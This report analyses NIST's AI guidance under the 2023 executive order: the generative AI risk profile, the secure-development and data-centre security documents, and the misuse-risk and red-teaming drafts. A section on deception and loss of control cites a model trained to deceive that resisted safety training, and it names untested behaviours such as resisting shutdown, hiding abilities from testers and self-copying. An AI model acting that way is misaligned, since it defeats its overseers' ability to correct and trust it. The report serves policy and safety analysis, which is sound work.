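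OMB's circular lists openness and balance among the five attributes of consensus standards. NIST's process did well on openness, because anyone could comment on the April drafts for free. It did less well on balance. The members of the generative AI working group were volunteers, and people whose employers paid them to attend could take part more easily. The count of 2,000 volunteers also does not show how many worked for AI developers, for their customers or for groups that represent the public.

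Consortium members also had continuing contact with NIST. Kelly said in June that their working groups had already been "invaluable" in giving feedback on several of the documents due under the order. Other organisations could respond to the December request and the April drafts, but did not have the same contact. Critics who worry about industry influence find this access the most troubling part of the process, because it meant that companies that build AI could help shape the advice on how to build it safely. Their involvement does not prove that they weakened the advice, and NIST needed their help because AI companies know far more than anyone else about how they train and test their own models.

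A formal standards process would not necessarily have reduced the influence of large companies. A subcommittee of NIST's advisers examined American participation in international standards work and found that smaller companies struggled with the cost. Foreign experts also had trouble getting visas for meetings in the United States. The subcommittee's contributors stressed that industry leads the American system. A small organisation could probably have more influence by commenting on a NIST draft than by sending someone to standards meetings for three years.

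Not waiting for agreement also has advantages. A three-year process that began with the order would have ended in late 2026, after developers had released several new generations of models. European bodies drafting standards for the AI Act by consensus have missed their original deadlines. In a consensus process, companies can also hold out against a recommendation that would cost them money, whereas NIST could include it over their objections. But companies that never agreed to a recommendation may feel less need to follow it.

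NIST defended its process by saying that it was open and that the guidance would keep developing. Locascio told the advisory committee that public responses were critical because everything NIST produced was voluntary. Tabassi said NIST worked openly and transparently with the whole community, and she called its online collection of AI risk guidance a work in progress. Jason Matusow, who led the advisers' standards subcommittee, suggested that NIST and the consortium could produce material and pass it to standards bodies. On that view, the July 2024 documents were early contributions to consensus standards, and the rushed schedule mattered less because others could correct the mistakes.

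But correcting them would take time and staff, and both depended on continued political support. Locascio stepped down at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, the private organisation that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). Trump revoked the order later that January, less than six months after NIST published the final texts.

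## The generative AI risk profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or GenAI Profile, is a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. It lists 12 risks and groups 212 suggested actions under the AI RMF's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Any organisation that designs, develops or uses generative AI can follow it.

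A company that carried out every action in the profile would have policies, plans and test records for most of the known problems with generative AI. It would still have to choose its own tests and decide how much risk to accept. NIST excluded risks that it considered speculative, and the final text has much less on deceptive AI than the April 2024 draft. NIST appears not to have revised the profile by the end of September 2026.

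### The 12 risks

NIST included risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The examples below also come from the profile.

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | A design tool helps someone create a new harmful agent |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output, often called hallucination | A false summary of a patient's records leads to a wrong diagnosis |
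| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, or advice to self-harm or break the law | A user words a request so that it gets past the model's restrictions |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data, or correct guesses about private matters | A model reveals sensitive information from its training data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of energy and other resources | Training one model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York |
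| Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotyped or overly uniform output, or worse performance for some groups | Image generators show too few women when asked for judges or chief executives |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it | A user assumes that AI output is better than other sources |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moves the stock market |
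| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems | An attacker hides instructions in data that a chatbot will read |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets | A model repeats copyrighted text from its training data |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of adults without their consent | A website sells fake intimate images of real people |
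| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that a company cannot trace or check | Errors in a test dataset distort the choice of a model |

NIST did not rank the risks. In April it asked commenters whether to sort them into categories. In July it put one possible grouping in a footnote: faults in the model, misuse by people, and effects on society. Data privacy falls into all three, which may be why NIST left the grouping optional.

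### How the suggested actions work

The profile lists its actions in tables, one for each AI RMF subcategory it covers. Each action has an identifier, a sentence or more of advice, and the names of the risks it addresses. In MS-2.7-008, for example, "MS" stands for measure, "2.7" is the subcategory on security and resilience, and "008" marks the eighth action in that table. The advice is to verify that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has not weakened the model's safety and security controls. NIST linked this action to three risks: information integrity, information security, and dangerous, violent or hateful content.

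Below each table, NIST listed the kinds of work involved, such as AI development or procurement. The list helps an organisation find the right people, but it applies to the whole table rather than to each action, so a company that only uses other companies' models has to work out which actions are meant for developers.

The measure function has the most actions, at 72, followed by govern with 58, manage with 43 and map with 39. The actions cover 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. NIST skipped the other 23 because it built the profile mainly on the work of its public working group, which dealt with only four topics: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

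### The working group's four topics

Governance means an organisation's internal rules and its dealings with suppliers. NIST suggests that companies extend existing controls, such as audits and acceptable use policies, to generative AI. A company that buys a model can ask the supplier for a list of the model's software components and can write security requirements into the contract. NIST also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated risk to public safety.

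Content provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. Companies can keep this record with watermarks, digital fingerprints or metadata such as the date of creation and the model used. The aim is to let people tell synthetic content from authentic content and trace harmful material to its source.

NIST acknowledges that current methods of pre-deployment testing may be inadequate. A model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable at the job, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. NIST recommends adding surveys and focus groups to gather outside feedback, field tests under realistic conditions, and red-teaming. Red teams can consist of specialists, members of the public or both, and can use AI to generate attacks. NIST warns that the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise.

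On the same day as the profile, NIST also released Dioptra, free software for testing how well AI systems withstand attacks. In *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2024) described Dioptra as the product of the order's request for testing environments.

Incident disclosure was the least developed of the four topics. NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collected incidents, but their selection was ad hoc and sometimes based on the amount of media coverage. NIST did not create a reporting channel in the profile, but it suggested that companies record errors and near misses, share information about incidents, and consider writing guidelines for public reports.

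The choice of topics affected how much advice each risk received. About 70 actions address information integrity, the risk most closely connected to provenance. About 30 address CBRN weapons, and only four address environmental impacts.

### An example: chemical and biological weapons

NIST defines the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as easier access to harmful information or design capabilities related to these weapons or other dangerous materials. It distinguishes chatbots from specialised tools that scientists use to design molecules. Recent studies had found that language models gave minimal help beyond that of a search engine in planning a biological attack, and NIST noted that an attacker would also need expertise, materials and equipment. Specialised tools might provide capabilities that chatbots lack, such as designing new chemical or biological agents.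 NIST recommended monitoring both kinds of system and the data and tools they can access.

Five of the actions for this risk show how a developer might manage it from planning to release.

| Action | What the company does | What it must decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-003 | Before developing a highly capable model, writes a plan for regular tests of CBRN and hacking capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results | Which tests to use and how often to run them |
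| GV-1.3-002 | Sets minimum thresholds and reviews them when deciding whether to release the model | Where to set the thresholds |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verifies that the system properly handles malicious requests, including requests for help with weapons | What counts as proper handling and how many failures to accept |
| MG-3.1-004 | Takes "reasonable measures" to review training data for CBRN information and removes it where appropriate | Which measures are reasonable and what to remove |
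| GV-1.3-007 | Makes a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable | What is unacceptable and who can order the halt |

A company that did all five would have a test plan, release thresholds, test results, a record of its data review and a plan for stopping. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result later, and an outside reviewer could examine the documents.

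Two developers could truthfully claim to have followed the five actions after running very different tests. One might ask its model 50 dangerous questions and approve the release if the model refuses 45. Another might hire biologists to measure over several weeks how much the model helps beginners, and approve the release only if they find almost no benefit. The profile has no benchmark that a customer could use to judge whether either test was good enough.

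NIST suggests using external evaluators, and involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. But it doesn't specify what qualifications evaluators need, and the company can overrule them.

### Changes between the draft and the final text

The April draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also listed 12 risks, although the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had 13. For the final text, NIST renamed some of them and moved hate speech from the bias category to the one for dangerous content. The number of actions fell from more than 400 to 212, and the tables shrank from 52 pages to 35. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's guide to the final text, still gave the draft's figure of over 400 actions.

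Part of the reduction came from editing. NIST had asked commenters whether it could combine or condense actions, and it cut the first table from six actions to one, but versions of at least three of the others reappeared in later tables. Some advice also became weaker. In April, NIST recommended telling users that they were dealing with generative AI, but in July it suggested only that companies "consider" doing so in relevant contexts. The April draft also recommended policies to ensure that training data contained no CBRN information, while the final text has only the "reasonable measures" in MG-3.1-004.

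Other advice became stronger. The draft recommended policies to restrict the use of generative AI for making child sexual abuse material, while the final text recommends policies and mechanisms that prevent systems from generating it. Jessica Newman, who directed the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller that the final text was clearer in many places and included important new actions such as threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack or misuse a system).

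The most significant structural change was that NIST removed the minimum set of actions. In the draft, it labelled some subcategories "foundational" and recommended that organisations treat the actions under them as a minimum. These subcategories included complying with the law and matching risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST dropped the label in July without explaining why in the text. It also stopped calling the working group's process "consensus-driven", which was probably a fair correction.

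### Deception, autonomy and loss of control

NIST limited the final profile to risks for which there was existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It explained that some risks were unknown or hard to estimate, that outsiders knew little about training data, and that the science of measuring AI risk was immature. This is a reasonable position for a measurement agency, since companies can do little with advice to test for risks that nobody knows how to measure. It may also have been politically safer, since the leaders of the House Science Committee had doubts about AI safety research.

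The decision mattered most for deception, autonomy and loss of human control. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists evading human control through deception as one of three examples of serious risk. A footnote in the profile quotes the definition but leaves out the examples, as did the draft.

The draft did cover deception by AI systems in its description of human-AI configuration, along with badly specified goals, which can cause a model to act in ways its developers did not intend. NIST cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and then could not correct it with standard safety techniques. The final profile omits the experiment and both risks. Under confabulation, it does mention that a model could falsely claim to be human, and it calls the ways models may deceive people an emerging area of study.

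The evidence rule does not fully explain the cut. NIST kept the CBRN risk even though the studies it cited had found little added danger from language models, so a risk did not need alarming evidence to qualify. The deception experiment also provided some evidence, since it showed that deception could survive safety training. It did not show that models would develop deception on their own, because the researchers had trained the model to deceive. NIST could have explained that limitation in a sentence and kept the risk in the profile.

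Autonomy receives even less attention. The profile mentions "autonomous agents" once, in a long list of security threats. The advice closest to loss of control is that companies should make sure they can deactivate a system, set criteria for doing so, and plan how to tell the people affected. These actions would help with a faulty chatbot, but none of the 212 actions is to test whether a model would resist being switched off, hide its abilities from testers or copy itself to another computer. The order, by contrast, had required developers to report the results of any self-replication tests.

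A company could include such behaviour under MS-3.2-001, which recommends a process for identifying emerging risks, but it would have to design the tests without NIST's help. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse risk, released the same day, did not provide that help because they focused on people who deliberately use models to cause harm.

NIST also left out some risks unrelated to advanced future systems. Newman said that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups for a category on jobs and the workplace. NIST noted in a footnote that fewer studies had examined the labour market effects of generative AI than those of AI in general.

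### Criticisms and replies

The profile is long for a voluntary document. Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* said the April drafts totalled more than 200 pages and called them "substantial but incremental". Even after NIST's cuts, a small business would have to read 35 pages of tables to find the advice it needed. NIST says nobody has to do everything, because many actions apply only to some organisations or uses. It also planned an online version that users could search by keyword and risk, which would make the length less of a problem.

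The lack of priorities is harder to defend. The profile gives the action on preventing child sexual abuse material the same standing as one that suggests using charts to explain a model's behaviour to non-technical people. NIST advises organisations to direct resources according to how severe and likely the harms are. That makes sense, since a bank and a film studio face different dangers, but NIST could also have kept the short list of basics for everyone that the draft had labelled "foundational".

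The profile has no numerical thresholds either. NIST could reasonably argue that any limit it set in July 2024 would have rested on weak measurements and might soon have become outdated. NIST did recommend that companies set minimum thresholds before release, which goes a little further than the AI RMF, where it asked them to determine their risk tolerance. But as with the AI RMF, a company can choose a lenient limit.

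Outsiders cannot easily verify that a company has followed the profile. NIST recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and reports to people inside and outside the company, but it does not certify companies or collect the results. A customer could require both in a contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested another incentive to adopt the practices, since companies may be able to cite them when defending against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. That would give companies a reason to keep good records, but also to choose the actions that look best on paper.

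### The profile since July 2024

NIST wrote in 2024 that future revisions of the profile would add risks, actions and AI RMF subcategories as evidence emerged. Its catalogue entry for the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), was updated on 8 April 2026 but still showed the July 2024 text and listed no successor. The abstract still described the document as "pursuant to" Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 15 months earlier.

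NIST did change how it presented the profile. In January 2025, NIST's AI RMF page introduced the profile as partly a response to the order. A year later, the introduction no longer mentioned the order but was otherwise much the same. By 30 September 2026, NIST had renamed its main AI page to match the government's new term for AI, as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) shows. The page still listed the AI RMF, along with a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

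The 2024 text therefore still seems to be current, although there is a plan to revise the AI RMF itself. A Texas law now refers to the profile by name. The profile's age weakens the case for NIST's decision on scope, because leaving out a risk until there is evidence for it works only if NIST adds the risk once the evidence appears. More than two years after publication, companies that consulted the profile on biological weapons were still reading about studies of models from 2024 or earlier.

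## The secure development guidance for AI models

NIST published SP 800-218A, a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), on the same day as the GenAI Profile. It is written for organisations that build or buy AI models and covers only cybersecurity, such as how to stop people stealing a model or corrupting its training data. It had a better chance of becoming binding than NIST's other documents under the order, because federal software suppliers already had to attest that they followed parts of the SSDF. But the attestation almost certainly never included the AI practices, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) abolished the requirement in January 2026.

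### Audiences and scope

Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A for three audiences:

- AI model producers, which develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models
- AI system producers, which build software that uses such models
- AI system acquirers, which buy products or services that use AI

For example, a hospital that buys a transcription tool is an acquirer, the tool's maker is a system producer, and the company that developed the underlying language model is a model producer. Booth and colleagues suggest that the acquirer agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its share.

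The guidance covers model development, from collecting data to training, testing and building the model into other software. Like the SSDF, it excludes deployment and operation. It also leaves out privacy, copyright and bias, and refers readers to other NIST documents for those. It treats code written by people and code written by AI the same way, because developers should check all code before using it.

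### How the table works

The main part of SP 800-218A is a 12-page table with five columns and 48 tasks, 42 of which come from the SSDF. The entry below is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

| Column | What it contains | Entry for task PW.3.1, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A broad goal | Confirm the integrity of data before using it to train or test a model |
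| Task | An action towards that goal | Analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering |
| Priority | High, medium or low | High |
| Recommendations, considerations and notes | Advice specific to AI | Verify where the data came from, if known, and consider having a person examine it |
| References | Related passages in other documents | The AI RMF and a list of common weaknesses in language model applications |

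A recommendation is something the organisation should do, and a consideration is something it should think about doing. Each has its own identifier, such as PW.3.1.R1, so a customer can cite a single recommendation in a contract.

Unlike the GenAI Profile, SP 800-218A ranks its tasks by priority. The ranking helps only a little in deciding where to start, since 21 tasks are high priority, 22 are medium and 5 are low. Organisations can also change the priorities and leave out items that don't suit them.

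### What NIST added for AI

The tasks fall into the SSDF's four groups. NIST added AI advice to most of them, but 10 of the 48 have none.

| Group | Tasks | Some of the advice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | 14 | Train staff on threats to AI models, and watch development systems for suspicious activity |
| Protect the software | 6 | Guard weights and training data, and record a model's origin |
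| Produce well-secured software | 19 | Scan models for malware and backdoors, and test them again after retraining |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | 9 | Decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version |

Of the six new tasks, three are about checking data before use, two are about protecting data and weights from theft or tampering, and one is about monitoring development systems. Booth and colleagues explain that AI blurs the usual boundary between code and data. A developer can review every line of its code and still produce an unsafe model if someone has tampered with the training data.

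Developers often do not know where all their data came from. In Task PW.3.2, NIST therefore asks them to track the origin of data when they know it and to document which data has no known origin. This is realistic, but a developer could complete the task by recording that most of its data has no known origin. NIST only asks developers to consider disclosing these origins to others.

The guidance is firmer on the origin of models. It says developers should record the software libraries, frameworks and training pipelines behind each model, and keep track of models derived from it. A company that obtains a model from someone else should verify its origin and integrity, scan it for malicious content and test it thoroughly before use. These checks matter most for companies that build on models downloaded from the internet, since they did not see how the models were trained.

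### An example: protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying the developer and can try to remove its safeguards. A developer that followed SP 800-218A would protect the weights in several steps:

1. It would include theft of the weights in its threat modelling (PW.1.1).
2. It would store the weights separately from the training data and limit access to the people and programs that need it (PS.1.3). Even they should have only indirect access (PS.1.1), for instance through a program that runs the model but does not let them copy the file.
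3. It would add protections in proportion to the risk. NIST's examples include encryption, requiring several people to authorise an action, and "air-gapped" computers with no connection to outside networks (PS.1.3).
4. It would monitor the systems that hold the weights and set up alerts for activity that passes a risk threshold (PO.5.3).
5. It would sign released models digitally so that customers could detect tampering (PS.2.1).

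Some of this is specific enough for an auditor to check. For example, if an engineer can copy the weights to a laptop, the developer has not limited people to indirect access. But the strongest measures are optional. NIST asks developers only to consider preventing all human access to the weights, and it mentions an air gap only as an example of extra protection. The developer also chooses the threshold for alerts and decides how much protection the risk warrants.

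SP 800-218A also excludes deployment, so it has no detailed advice on securing the servers that run a commercial model for customers, even though those servers hold the model's weights. It does recommend that developers minimise direct access to models wherever they store or run them.

### Comparison with graded security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sets security levels that rise with the abilities of the attackers a developer needs to keep out. SP 800-218A has no such levels. It rates some tasks "high" priority, but the rating reflects how important a task is, not how well the developer must do it. A company that protects its weights with ordinary passwords and one that can keep out a foreign intelligence service may therefore both say they restrict access.

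Graded levels are more useful to outsiders than the ungraded protections in SP 800-218A. A customer or regulator can ask which level a developer has reached, and the developer can commit to reaching a higher one before it trains a more dangerous model. With SP 800-218A, an outsider would have to ask about each protection and then judge whether together they were strong enough.

NIST had some reason to avoid security levels, since its guidance is for everyone from start-ups adapting public models to the largest AI companies. Keeping the weights secret makes no sense for a model that anyone can download, and NIST limits that advice to closed models. Levels also do little unless someone checks that developers meet them. But a developer that chooses its own standard has a reason to plan only for weak attackers, because strong security is expensive and others would bear much of the harm from a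 stolen model. NIST could have recommended a minimum level for dual-use foundation models and left other developers free to choose.

### Supplier attestation and its repeal

OMB could have made parts of SP 800-218A compulsory for federal suppliers fairly easily. The standard process for OMB's 2022 attestation requirement took effect across the government in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). SP 800-218A uses the same structure and numbering as the SSDF, so OMB could have added the task on protecting model weights to the required practices without waiting for NIST to write new guidance.

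SP 800-218A does not appear to have changed what companies had to attest to when selling software to federal agencies. Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* traced the selection of the required practices to Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021, three years before SP 800-218A existed. An AI company that sold software to agencies may have had to attest to ordinary practices, such as securing its development systems, but probably not to anything NIST had written specifically for AI.

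The requirement remained in force throughout 2025. On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded the 2022 memo and a 2023 update to it. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

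Lipner, who directs the software security group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He wrote that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements already, and that SAFECode's main concern was that the attestation covered too few of them. A small supplier without such a programme would still face the burden. This suggests that the requirement was easiest to meet for the companies that least needed it, and that its main value was to put pressure on the others.

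Each agency now sets its own requirements. It may still use the attestation form and may require suppliers to provide a list of their software's components on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the form and other materials from the old policy as "discretionary resources". Morrison Foerster expected the change to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, because requirements could differ between agencies.

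OMB's memo also points agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices". It does not name SP 800-218A, which NIST publishes as a separate document, so it is unclear whether OMB meant to include it. The memo does not prevent an agency from writing NIST's advice on model weights into a contract, but an official would have to choose to do so, and suppliers would no longer face one rule across the government. Defence contractors may face firmer requirements because Congress has ordered a security framework for the military's AI that covers model weights (Ferraro, 2026, *CMMC For AI?*).

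### The SSDF revision

When OMB dropped the attestation requirement, NIST was a week from closing comments on a new version of the SSDF. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, in response to Trump's Executive Order 14306. They added a practice on improving security processes over time and another on making software updates reliable. NIST listed no AI-specific changes in its summary of the draft.

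NIST planned to finish SSDF version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but on 13 April its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1 as the final text and SP 800-218A as its companion for AI. SP 800-218A is based on version 1.1, so it has no AI advice for the two practices that version 1.2 adds. One of them recommends testing updates and preferably letting customers control them. This would be relevant to AI because a company that runs its model on its own servers can change the model for all its customers at once.

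In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI (NIST, 2025). It was also adapting its catalogue of security controls for AI systems.

### The 2026 draft on AI data centres

NIST partly addressed the gap on deployment in SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres that it released on 27 July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance, and covers both the systems that train models and those that run them for customers. The draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

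Guo and Tomlinson identify several ways to steal a model. An employee could copy the weights, or an attacker could break in through the low-level software that starts a server. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need them. The draft also treats AI agents, which can act on their own, as possible insider threats alongside staff.

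The draft recommends logging questions and answers to detect suspicious patterns, and checking every request, including those from inside the network. It also recommends hardware that keeps data isolated and encrypted during processing, and human approval before a new model goes into use. These measures cover much that SP 800-218A left out. The draft does not cover buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains or personnel, which NIST plans to address separately.

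Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices. They call it "of great importance" to categorise the security requirements for data and model weights, but they do not propose any categories or levels. They also do not cite SP 800-218A, although both documents deal with protecting weights, so a developer would have to work out how the two relate.

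Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the finished guidance could end up in federal contracts, as some of NIST's other security publications have. The draft is not ready for that use because it analyses threats and suggests possible solutions but sets no requirements that a supplier could meet. NIST intends to write more detailed guidelines later.

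## The red-teaming and misuse-risk guidelines

NIST responded to the order's request for red-teaming guidelines with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Its AI Safety Institute released a first draft on the deadline, 26 July 2024, and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST still called the document a draft in October 2026.

The drafts describe how a developer can reduce the risk that people will deliberately use its models to cause harm. The recommended practices start before training and end with public reports on incidents. Red-teaming is only one of the 20 practices in the second draft, and the institute specified no test, minimum effort or pass mark for it. A red-teaming standard would have been hard to write, because what a red team finds depends on its time, skill and access to the model, and a model may still be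 dangerous even if the team finds nothing.

### The seven objectives

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) cites the order's red-teaming clause as part of its basis. It covers deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems or generating sexual images of children. It does not cover accidents, bias, discrimination or hallucination. Its main audience is the company that first develops a model, since that company knows the most about the model and decides how to release it.

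The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), keeps this structure. Each of its seven objectives has two to five practices. Under each practice, the institute lists recommendations and the records a developer could keep as evidence. A developer may use a different practice if it can explain why that works at least as well.

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles. Each profile names a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could result. The developer estimates how likely and how serious each harm is.
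2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards and plans the time, money and research they will need. It also decides what to do if tests show that the safeguards are inadequate.
3. **Protect the model from unauthorised access (if necessary).** The developer considers who might steal the model, including its own staff, and sets its security accordingly. If safety depends on keeping the model secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough.
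4. **Measure misuse risk.** The developer tests the model's dangerous capabilities during training, after training and again inside a finished product. Separately, a red team tries to get past the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.** The developer adds safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and assesses the risk that remains. It should consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after the release.
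6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** The developer watches for misuse while protecting users' privacy, and prepares for incidents. It also promises not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pays rewards for the flaws they report.
7. **Disclose risk management practices.** The developer publishes regular transparency reports, shares more detail with other companies where appropriate, and sends verified reports of misuse to incident databases.

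A threat profile determines which capabilities the developer tests, and the results determine which safeguards it needs and what the red team should attack. Each profile also breaks the threat into a chain of tasks, which helps developers avoid exaggerating the danger, since a chatbot may help with only one or two of them.

The institute recommends changing or delaying a release if the developer cannot manage the risk adequately. The developer makes the final judgement, because what counts as adequate depends on its own risk tolerance, as it does in the AI RMF.

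### Changes in the second draft

The public had about six weeks, until 9 September 2024, to comment on the first draft, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Four months after comments closed, the institute published a version that left out some of the first draft's firmest advice.

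| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to capabilities and consider the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Members of the red team | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose people who can do the task, with independence as one factor |
| How long the results are valid | State the period they cover | Consider ways around the safeguards that may become public |
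| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent parties with the power to publicise failings | Other developers and companies that use or distribute AI, as appropriate |

NIST announced five main updates to the guidelines but mentioned none of the changes in this table. The loss of the thresholds probably matters most. Without a limit set in advance, a developer only has to explain why it thinks its safeguards are adequate, which is easier to do after the fact.

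The change to red teams is easier to defend. Employees know their company's model well and can examine confidential details, so a team of only outsiders might miss weaknesses that insiders would find. But employees have a reason to want the model to pass. The second draft still recommends avoiding conflicts of interest but does not make outside experts the default.

The second draft still advises developers to halt work on a model that must stay secret if they cannot protect it well enough. It also extends the reporting process to concerns from the public, while the first draft covered only employees and contractors.

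Three new appendices make the second draft much more detailed. One describes ways to measure risk, from written questions to supervised laboratory work. The other two apply the guidelines to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute suggests considering attackers such as an organised violent group, a trained scientist working alone, and a person with few skills or resources. A model that helps the scientist little could help the unskilled person a great deal. The institute also notes that government agencies, unlike companies, have secret information about real threats.

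### Marginal risk and open-weight models

The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The first draft recommended a similar comparison when estimating the impact of misuse, but the second applies it throughout. Under this approach, a developer would not count information that anyone can find in a library as a danger of its model.

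The estimated increase in risk depends on the baseline. The institute lists existing AI models among the tools to compare against. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each may find only a small increase in risk, even if the increases add up to a large one over several years. The institute recommends updating estimates as conditions change, but it gives no fixed baseline for measuring the total increase.

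Marginal risk is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a similar model is already available for download, releasing another may add little risk. NIST said it had revised the guidelines to make them more useful and proportionate for developers of open-weight models. For instance, the third objective, managing the risk of model theft, applies only "if necessary" in the second draft, because theft is not a concern when the weights are freely available.

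Neither of the institute's drafts advises against releasing a model's weights. The second draft suggests offering the model through an API first, which lets customers use it on the developer's servers. The developer can then see how people use the model and can still withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little to take them back or prevent people from modifying them. It can ask websites that host the model to report misuse and can apply what it learns to its next model, but most safeguards have to be in place before the release.

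### Advice for other companies and the public

The first draft mentions other companies, evaluators and government agencies but says little about what they should do. The second has advice for eight groups:

- cloud companies, which can protect the weights they store for developers
- websites that host models, which can set terms of use and look for misuse
- companies that adapt a model or build products with it, which can use the developer's risk information as a starting point
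- app stores and other platforms that distribute AI products, which can add safeguards and share evidence of misuse
- outside evaluators and auditors, who can help define standards for safety tests
- academics and independent researchers, who can develop better safeguards and tests
- government agencies, which can study sensitive threats in secret and prosecute criminals
- users and the public, who can report misuse and flaws

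The guidelines give most groups only a few sentences. The institute did not say who is responsible if, for example, a developer and a company building a product on its model each assume the other has tested the safeguards. It did recommend that developers tell these companies how to manage misuse risk. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, praised the expanded guidance for other actors.

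### What commenters disputed

One dispute was over how much the institute could reasonably expect when the science was so immature. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to give technical guidance where it could and label the remaining practices "aspirational". SIIA also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike.

The institute partly accepted these points. In the second draft, it noted that current science may make some objectives hard to achieve in full, and that the practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. But it did not specify which practices it thinks are achievable now.

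Other commenters thought the draft omitted important risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, recommended in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that the guidelines separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. It also asked for a way to report misuse after deployment and for advice on systems in which several AI models interact, since misuse of one could spread to the others.

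The seven objectives in the second draft do not cover interactions between models. Both drafts recommend reporting misuse to incident databases, but the institute did not set up its own reporting channel.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. NIST did not say whose comments led to which changes, so it is unclear how much any one group influenced the text.

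### Why a red-teaming standard is hard to write

Under a good standard, two competent teams that tested the same model would reach similar conclusions. Red teams often can't reach such agreement, because a determined team may find a weakness that another misses. The institute acknowledged in the second draft that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards will work in real conditions.

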